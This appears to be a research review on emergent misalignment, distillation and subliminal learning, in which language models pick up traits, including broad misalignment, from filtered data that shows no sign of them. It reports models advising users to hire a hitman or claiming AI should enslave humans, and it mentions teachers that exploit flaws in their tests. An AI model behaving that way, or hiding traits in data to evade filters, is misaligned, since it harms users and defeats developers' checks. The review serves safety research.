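Training on one visible fault can cause a student to misbehave on subjects absent from the training data. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws and no explanation. They asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what to do about boredom or a bad marriage. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting that the user hire a hitman, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

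The fine-tuned model did not show similar misbehaviour when the user in each training example had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, or when the training code was secure. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, because an assistant that slips flaws into a user's program looks malicious and the fine-tuned model generalises from that.

The model that wrote the flawed code need not give violent advice itself, so this is not strictly inheritance. A developer could test the teacher for such advice, find none, and still produce a student that gives it. In an experiment closer to inheritance, Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue number sequences, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same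 format as the training data. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, so a careful reader might have noticed something odd.

The strength of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

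$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the distance to the worst possible rate. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, between 0.197 and 0.306 for five other models, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Control models that learned good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

The two most resistant models were also the newest, but this doesn't show that newer models are safer. Domingues and colleagues used a fine-tuning method that adjusts only part of a model, and they suspect it had less effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture. And although Gemma 4's average was low, it shifted by 0.425 in deception. At the other extreme, Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been ordinary mistakes.

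The results also depend on the test questions. On the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight open-weight models, although it did increase discrimination. Domingues and colleagues scored only answers, so their results don't show whether misaligned reasoning traces have the same effect on a student model.

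Two other follow-ups bear on how well filtering might work. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of the bad examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. A filter that caught 95% of the bad examples could therefore still leave a serious problem if it missed the most influential ones. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data quickly reverses the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

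### Similar answers from different companies

If many developers train on the same few teachers, models from different companies should make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

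Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key also make capable models look alike, since they will give the same correct answer and have it marked wrong. This could partly explain why Kim and colleagues found more agreement among more accurate models, even those with different makers and architectures. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8.

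A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which is hard to explain by chance. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Distillation could produce such a match, but so could a shared base model.

Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

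Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed probability that two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. By chance they would agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. If they agree with probability 0.70, $\kappa$ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38.

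Across 130 models, $\kappa$ rose with capability. To limit the influence of distillation, Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. This excludes cases where a company distilled its own models, but not cases where developers trained on the outputs of a competitor's model or an open-weight model such as Qwen. The trend was stronger among fine-tuned models, which could be because they shared teachers or because they were fine-tuned with similar methods.

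Models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to models from many companies and compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose answers were 81% similar on average, used some of the same phrases in an advertisement, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues say the cause is unclear and mention shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possibilities.

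Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with clearly different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, which the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in that study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. For example, 80.5% of the 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models compared it to a river.

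People also compare time to a river, and neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. This supports the claim that models are unusually alike, but it doesn't favor any particular explanation. Companies train on overlapping web pages, some of which contain chatbot transcripts, and use similar methods to turn base models into assistants. The experiments by Sun and colleagues show that distillation can make two models' styles converge, but leaderboard data can't show how much of the similarity between commercial models is due to distillation.

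### Mistakes and safeguards that don't pass

Students don't copy everything in their training data. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had small models label examples for larger students, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy was 75.1% before training, and their teachers' was 79.2%. After training on the teachers' labels, the students reached 82.5%, so they had not adopted all of the teachers' mistakes. On questions that the teacher got wrong but the student could answer when trained on correct labels instead, students trained only on the teacher's labels still got 71.9% right.

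A student also inherits less if the teacher judges answers instead of writing them. When Li and colleagues trained students on the teachers' preferences between pairs of answers, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when they trained students on the teachers' own answers.

A student model may also often fail to inherit refusals of dangerous requests. Anthropic argues that models built by distilling Claude without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. The student would then have some of Claude's abilities without its restrictions, and anyone could use it if the developer released the weights. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this.

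The argument is plausible because a student can learn refusals from a teacher only if the training data contain them, and the campaigns that Anthropic described mostly collected examples of programming, reasoning and tool use. A developer who keeps only successful answers would also discard most refusals. Some safeguards, such as a separate filter that screens users' requests, aren't in the teacher's answers at all.

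Studies of other kinds of fine-tuning have found mixed effects on refusals. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the new data are harmless. But in their own experiments, average refusal rates changed little, from a fall of 6.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.8, depending on the model. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. However, all these models had learned to refuse before the experiments began, whereas a developer who distils Claude into a base model starts with no refusal training to preserve.

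A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a base model on a cautious teacher's programming answers and another copy on human answers to the same prompts, then give both copies harmful requests. If both complied equally often, the teacher's caution would not have passed to the student trained on its answers. The developer could still add safety training afterwards, so a student that lacks its teacher's safeguards may have others.

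## Traits passed on through data that shows no sign of them

Developers can try to filter out traits that appear in the training text, but a student model can also acquire a trait from text whose content is unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model only on lists of numbers written by a model that preferred owls, and the fine-tuned model came to prefer owls too. Unlike the imitation of visible content, this effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, so the risk is much greater for some lineages than for others.

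### The owl experiment

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student:

1. Cloud and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it to love owls. This made it the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discarded every answer that was not a plain list of numbers in the required format.
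4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction, and then asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

They repeated this with other animals and with trees. The students named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release about the version of the paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. Control students, which trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named it 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone can't explain the difference. The preference also passed to students when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

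Cloud and colleagues then tested a more worrying case, in which the teacher had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code. They had it write number sequences and removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, which had appeared often in the earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues. A student trained on the remaining sequences still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only traces that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. The student again became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This version is the closest to ordinary practice, since developers routinely fine-tune on reasoning traces they have checked for correct answers.

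Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed subtle references to the trait by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and showing a model many examples in a single prompt. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. Better evidence against such references comes from changing the student. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, passed the preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a coded reference to owls that any reader could learn, Qwen2.5 should have picked it up too.

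Later work found the effect in other kinds of training and output. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass through a judge's scores, so the teacher may not need to write any of the training text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used number sequences to pass an animal preference to a model that handles both text and images. When this model interpreted prompts for an image generator, the generator drew the preferred animal more often. Preferences for a colour or a style did not carry over to the images.

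### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a single small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are. The proof is short for a loss based on squared error.

The teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small step of size $\varepsilon$ to reduce its loss $L_T$, which might be low when the model names owls. Its new weights are $\theta_0-\varepsilon g$, where $g$ is the gradient of $L_T$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The student then takes a step of size $\alpha$ to bring its output on an unrelated input $x$ closer to the teacher's.

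Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the output on $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. To first order, meaning that we ignore terms that become negligible for small steps, the teacher's output differs from the student's by $-\varepsilon Jg$. Gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by $-\alpha\varepsilon J^{\top}Jg$. The effect of this change on the teacher's loss, measured at the student's weights, is

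$$\Delta L_T\approx g^{\top}\left(-\alpha\varepsilon J^{\top}Jg\right)=-\alpha\varepsilon\lVert Jg\rVert^2$$

A squared length is never negative, so to first order the step can't raise the teacher's loss. It leaves the loss unchanged only if the teacher's own training had no effect on its output for $x$.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Suppose its score for owls is $a+2b$ and its output for a number prompt is $3a+b$. The teacher and student both start at $a=b=1$, with an owl score of 3 and a number output of 4. The teacher then takes a step of size 0.1 to raise its owl score, which moves its weights to 1.1 and 1.2. This raises its owl score to 3.5 and, as a side effect, its number output to 4.5.

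The student trains only on the number prompt, where its output is 0.5 too low. A step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 to $a$ and 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 to $b$. Its number output now matches the teacher's 4.5, and its owl score has risen to 1.15 + 2 × 1.05 = 3.25. The student has gained half of the teacher's increase without being trained on any question about animals.

The same calculation with other number prompts, and with a student that starts elsewhere, gives these results:

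| Student's starting weights | Output for the number prompt | Owl score before | Owl score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, same as teacher | $3a+b$ | 3 | 3.25 |
| 1 and 1, same as teacher | $3a-2b$ | 3 | 3.01 |
| 1 and 1, same as teacher | $2a-b$ | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 0, different from teacher | $3a+b$ | 2 | 1.25 |

For the prompt with output $3a-2b$, the teacher's training lowered the number output, but copying the lower output still raises the student's owl score slightly. In the last row, the student's number output starts at 6, far above the teacher's 4.5. Most of that gap comes from the different starting point and is unrelated to owls, so closing it can raise or lower the owl score, and in this row it lowers the score.

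The theorem covers a single training step by a student whose teacher has barely moved from their shared starting weights. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at those weights. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect is, so a trait could move in the teacher's direction by too little to notice.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a much simpler network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times to study what happens after the first training step. Their network has 13 outputs, one for each digit and three with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on 50,000 images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial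 weights as the teacher and trained on 60,000 images of random noise to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs.

The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, although it had never seen a digit or a label. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the two groups of outputs interact only through the layers they share. When the student adjusts those layers to match the three meaningless outputs, the layers also become more like the ones the teacher uses to recognise digits.

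Kitkana and Arora compared each training step with the step that would have most improved digit recognition. The two pointed in broadly the same direction in 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small shared component from every step, digit recognition fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. A slight bias that persists through training can therefore account for nearly all of the effect in this network.

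A developer worried about hidden traits can't easily use this as a remedy, because they usually don't know what to look for. Kitkana and Arora could remove the shared component because they knew the trait and had labelled digits to measure it. They also tried a general remedy called liminal training, which discourages the student from departing from its original outputs early on, but digit recognition still reached 49%.

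### How numbers could carry a preference

The theorem explains why a shared starting point helps, but it does not identify which features of a list of numbers carry a preference for owls. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms.

Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that some tokens are entangled, so that making one more likely also makes an unrelated one more likely. A language model scores over a hundred thousand possible tokens using an internal vector of only a few thousand numbers, so it can't adjust every score independently. If "owl" is entangled with "087", a teacher that favours owls will write 087 slightly more often, and a student that learns to write 087 will also favour owls.

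Token entanglement can't be the whole explanation. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the effect persists when the training data contain no entangled tokens. Blank and colleagues also point out that a student model that has acquired a preference for cats never names cats as its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely, the student should sometimes have named cats.

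Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to a small number of divergence tokens, which occur where a teacher that prefers cats and one that prefers dogs would write different next digits in a list. At most positions, the two would write the same digit. When they excluded the divergence tokens from the training loss, the effect disappeared. This shows which part of the data matters, but not how a few digits produce a general liking for cats.

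Blank and colleagues address that question with steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, shifts its behaviour in a particular direction. They calculated the teacher's vector as

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

where $h$ is the model's activation, $x$ is a number prompt, and $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ are system prompts with and without the preference. They calculated a similar vector for the student by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that the two vectors pointed in similar directions.

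Experiments on both the teacher and the student support a causal role for the vectors. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher but kept its system prompt, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. Adding the vector to a model without the prompt made that model's numbers transmit it. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model produced the trait, and undoing the change along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.

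Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector has some effects related to its meaning, such as more talk of owls, and others peculiar to one model, such as slightly different digits. The filter removes the talk of owls but leaves the changed digits. A student with the same weights can reproduce those digits by learning the vector, which also gives it the liking for owls. The same vector wouldn't produce the same digits in a different model. Consistent with this, steering Ai2's OLMo 3 towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with that trait had written.

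The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, those that a steering vector could make Qwen2.5 prefer were generally those it learned to prefer from training on numbers, with a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training on numbers had any effect.

Other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that students imitate a steering vector if experimenters applied one to the teacher, but not if the teacher got its trait from a prompt, as in the owl experiment. They also found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer, by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama. Blank and colleagues themselves say the vector doesn't account for all the effect.

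The evidence for steering is still better than the evidence for entangled tokens. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested how well different measures predict which traits a student gains. Across 12 experimental settings, a measure based on steering correlated with the actual changes at 0.35 to 0.81, while three measures based on entangled tokens correlated at −0.13 to 0.44. The divergence-token and steering-vector accounts are compatible, because the first concerns the data and the second concerns the change inside the student.

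### Whether it is an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning

Nearly all experiments with open-weight models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ determines how many numbers the developer trains, and $\alpha$ scales the change. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million weights, while a rank of 8 requires training only 64,000 numbers.

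Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. In their animal experiments, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in any of three models.

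These experiments don't rule out the effect in full fine-tuning, because they used little data. Nief and colleagues also used the same learning rate at every rank, although the best learning rate depends on the rank. When the learning rate is tuned, the same Qwen model acquires a preference from 10,000 examples at low ranks. With 250,000 examples it acquires the preference at every rank, and with close to one million it also does so under full fine-tuning. The additional examples must be new, since training 40 times on 10,000 examples is less effective than training twice on about 26,000. The digit network experiment is further evidence that the effect isn't a LoRA artefact, because it trained all of the student's weights. LoRA seems to reduce the amount of data needed for the effect to appear.

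Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend heavily on the system prompt. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the default system prompt used in training, which identifies the model as Qwen, and in 12.9% without a system prompt. Most of the effect came from LoRA's changes to how the model processed the word "Qwen" in that prompt. Students trained with a prompt that identified them as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers with that prompt, but in about 1% or fewer with the Qwen prompt.

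This makes subliminal learning a less reliable way for traits to spread, since companies that deploy a model often write their own system prompts. It also makes the trait easier to miss, because a tester who uses a different prompt from the one in training may see nothing unusual.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect more consistently in OpenAI's models than in open-weight ones, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the experiments on its models used LoRA. They also can't repeat those experiments, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4 models involved.

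### Results in other models

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested preferences for actors and politicians, and found that those for politicians passed on more strongly than those for animals. A Qwen student whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers to questions about its favourite politician, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Training on the numbers also made Qwen less likely to refuse such questions, which it otherwise did in 20% to 25% of cases. Preferences for elephants, dogs and tigers did not transfer to Qwen students,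 which became less likely to name these animals after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them.

The effect was weaker but still present when the teacher continued chess openings instead of lists of numbers. It grew when Van der Weijden and colleagues shortened the numbers from three digits to two and then one. They had expected the opposite, because shorter numbers would leave less room for a hidden signal. They suggest that the signal becomes more concentrated when the teacher has fewer tokens to choose from.

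The training also changed the format of Qwen's answers. In the control condition, about 99% of its answers to the animal questions named a single animal as requested. After training on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal, only about half did, and some of the others expressed the preference in another way. A developer might notice this change without knowing about the preference.

A negative result for one model may be due to the training method. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the numbers can contain enough information to identify the teacher's preference even when the student doesn't acquire it. When they trained only the student's embeddings (the vectors that represent its input tokens) or added extra tokens to its system prompt,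 some apparently immune models did acquire the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues used one LoRA recipe throughout, so Ministral may be immune only to that recipe.

In all these reproductions, the teacher and student started from the same model. When Cloud and colleagues paired different base models, the preference generally did not transfer, even between different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, an earlier saved set of weights. Cloud and colleagues therefore write in the abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, that the base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched".

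### Related traits move together

Students sometimes acquire a trait that resembles the teacher's instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong measured this with sets of 30 traits, such as 30 colours. For a teacher with trait $z$, they calculated how much the student's probability of answering with each trait $z'$ changed:

$$SL(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}\right]$$

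Here $q$ ranges over questions such as "What's your favorite color?", and the two probabilities are the student's before and after fine-tuning. In one experiment, fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than its probability of "emerald".

Transfer was stronger within groups of similar traits, such as shades of red or similar kinds of animals, in all 30 of Zhao and Zhong's experimental conditions. These covered five models and data that included numbers, code and mathematics solutions. The pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 and an older Mistral model, possibly because a change in probabilities can show up before it alters many answers.

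The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of cases, compared with the 3.3% expected if all 30 traits were equally likely to do so. In the other 75.3%, at least one other trait gained more.

Differences in how strongly related traits transfer can grow during training. After 50 steps on numbers from a teacher that preferred vermilion, the student's probabilities for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion had all risen by similar amounts relative to a control student. By the end, the gain in log-probability was 10.89 for red (more than 50,000 times as likely on average) and 6.21 for scarlet. The gain for vermilion was only 0.16 (about 1.2 times as likely), so a test for vermilion alone would have found almost nothing.

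If misalignment behaves the same way, a teacher with one bad tendency could pass on a related one. Zhao and Zhong studied only simple preferences, so this is speculation. *Nature Asia* notes the same limit in the original work, saying that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits and that researchers don't yet know how more complex ones transfer.

### Selected text that crosses between architectures

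Ordinary language can carry a hidden trait between unrelated models, which lists of numbers mostly can't. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues used a model to select existing text instead of writing new text. They started with a generic preference dataset, in which each prompt $p$ has a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. They then chose a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait and scored each example by how much that prompt increased the model's preference for $r^+$:

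$$\Delta=\log\frac{P(r^+\mid p,s)}{P(r^-\mid p,s)}-\log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}$$

Suppose the preferred answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. With the system prompt, these become −41 and −44. The difference grows from 2 to 3, so the score is 1. Aden-Ali and colleagues kept the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned a student model on them without the system prompt.

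The students acquired traits including a preference for an animal, a misaligned persona and a tendency to answer in a foreign language, even though the examples selected for the language experiment were all in English. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the conference abstract, reports that the same selected examples worked on models with different architectures. Hu and colleagues found this too when they selected examples from Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, to make models flatter the user or become misaligned.

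Each example is only weakly related to the trait, but the weak relationships add up. In lecture notes that share the paper's title, Syla and Li (2026) represent the training examples and the trait as directions in a space of about 10,000 dimensions. Suppose each of 10,000 examples has length 1, a component of 0.05 in the direction of the trait, and a remainder that points in a random direction. The components along the trait add up to 500. The remainders largely cancel, and their sum has a length of only about 100, so the sum of all the examples points mainly towards the trait.

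The traits can pass between different models if the models represent the same sentences in similar ways. Syla and Li assume this, and the transfer results support it. It could also explain why the results differ for numbers. Models trained on similar text learn similar relationships between ordinary sentences, but the effect of a preference for owls on a random digit is probably specific to one set of weights.

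Hu and colleagues cite evidence that traits can also pass between model families through natural text when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. In one such experiment, researchers told Gemma 3 12B to express love for a target, such as Catholicism, New York City or Stalin, while answering everyday prompts. Keyword filters and a language model that had been told the target removed suspicious answers, but Qwen and OLMo students still acquired the preferences. Some of the text contained hints, such as "a thorny crown" as a metaphor for homework, so the trait was well hidden but not wholly absent. Students did not always acquire the intended preference, and those trained on answers from the teacher that favoured Stalin often preferred Lenin.

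In all these experiments, researchers chose a trait and selected or generated text to convey it. The experiments are therefore good evidence about sabotage, in which an attacker plants a trait in a public dataset. A developer who uses a biased model to rank ordinary preference data might also pass on a trait by accident, but the effect would probably be weaker, because the ranking would mostly depend on the quality of the answers.

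### Which lineages are exposed

A developer who trains on a competitor's outputs usually starts from a different base model. So when DeepSeek or Moonshot trains its own model on Claude's answers, a preference hidden in code or mathematics would probably not pass to that model. The model could still copy visible traits, and broad conversational data might pass on some hidden ones.

A student model doesn't necessarily pick up hidden traits from a teacher in the same model family. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not other sizes of GPT-4.1. Within a company, developers most often distil a large model into a smaller one, and the two normally start from different weights even if they share a name and most of their training data. This kind of distillation may therefore be less prone to the effect than the models' shared family suggests.

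The risk is greater when a developer makes several specialised models from one base and uses them as teachers for another copy of that base, as NVIDIA did with at least some of the teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. If one of those teachers had a bad habit, such as exploiting flaws in its tests, the student might pick it up from examples in which the teacher behaved well. The transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggests that the risk also arises when a company trains a new version of a model from an older checkpoint and on the older version's outputs.

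Open-weight models create the same situation across companies, because many developers fine-tune the same Qwen or Llama base. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned several of these bases on reasoning traces from R1. Hidden traits were unlikely to pass at that step because R1 is unrelated to those bases. But if another developer fine-tunes the same Qwen base on answers from DeepSeek's Qwen-based model, the teacher and student share starting weights, even if the developers have no other connection. LoRA is popular with such developers because it is cheap, and in experiments it needs the fewest examples to pass on a trait.

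Real training data are also more mixed than the experimental data. In the owl experiment, every example came from one teacher with one strong preference. NVIDIA's fine-tuning data combine the outputs of several companies' models, most of which don't share a base with the student, and the rest of the training could weaken a trait passed on by any one of them. Cloud and colleagues showed that misalignment can pass through filtered reasoning traces when the teacher and student share a base model, but none of the published experiments described here has shown this happening by accident in a commercial model.

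## What happens to a trait over several generations of models

A student can become the next model's teacher, so a trait that passes once may pass again, and it could fade, hold steady or grow. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still listed whether traits persist through repeated distillation as a question worth investigating. Experiments with small open-weight models now suggest that copying alone usually weakens a trait or leaves it unchanged, and that growth mostly depends on how developers choose the training data.

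### Ten generations of a hidden preference

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the owl experiment to ten generations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named owls. This teacher, generation zero, then continued 30,000 lists of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, generation one, on the lists that passed a filter for digits and punctuation. Generation one then wrote the numbers for generation two, and so on to generation ten.

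Only the teacher trained on text about owls. Vo and colleagues ran three such lineages and asked each model 20 questions that required it to choose an animal, asking each question three times. They used a keyword search to count the answers that mentioned owls. A human reader checked 340 answers for an actual preference and agreed with the search every time.

The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in generation one and 21.1% in generation ten, while the original Qwen model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. The first step cost the most, and it was the only one that switched the training data from owl text to numbers. Over the next nine steps, the average factor per generation was

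$$\left(\frac{0.211}{0.556}\right)^{1/9}\approx 0.90$$

so each generation lost about 10% of the previous one's rate. The decline also slowed, from about 14% per generation in the first half of this period to 7% in the second. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the results. One keeps shrinking by 9% per generation and would reach about 3% by generation 30, while the other levels off at 23%. The second fits slightly better, but ten data points that depend on one another can't settle whether the preference would eventually disappear.

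These figures come from favourable lineages. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Vo and colleagues chose one of the three seeds used for these lineages in advance and the other two because a large share of their lists passed, so a randomly chosen teacher might do worse.

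In a fourth lineage, the teacher answered the number prompts mostly in words, which left only 444 lists for training, and the preference died out. When Vo and colleagues cut a successful teacher's data to 444 lists, students trained on them mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers on an earlier set of questions, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all the data. The small amount of data was therefore enough to explain the failure, and generating more lists might have passed the preference on.

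### A preference that depended on the system prompt

Vo and colleagues trained every generation with Qwen's default system prompt. When they removed it, the generation-ten students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. The generation-one students mentioned them in only two of 180, so most of the dependence on the prompt arose in the first step. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers without the prompt.

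An activation probe, a measurement of a model's internal state, still registered a difference. Let $h(M,q)$ be the activations of model $M$ at one layer after it has read question $q$. Vo and colleagues first calculated how far each teacher had moved, on average, from the original model $B$:

$$d_r=\mathbb{E}_q\big[h(\text{teacher}_r,q)-h(B,q)\big]$$

To score one lineage, they added the vectors $d$ from the other two lineages' teachers and scaled the sum to length 1. Calling the result $v$, the score of a student $S$ on question $q$ is

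$$\pi(S,q)=v\cdot\big[h(S,q)-h(B,q)\big]$$

The score measures how far the student has moved from the original model in the direction the teachers moved. Suppose the activations were only two numbers and $v$ was (0.6, 0.8). A teacher that moved by (6, 8) would score 10, and a student that moved by (4, 2) would score 4, or 40% of the teacher's score.

With the default prompt, the generation-ten students averaged 58% of their teachers' level. Without it, they scored 26% to 29%, and the score was positive for all 20 questions in all three lineages. Scores were close to zero in a control lineage whose first model had no preference to pass on.

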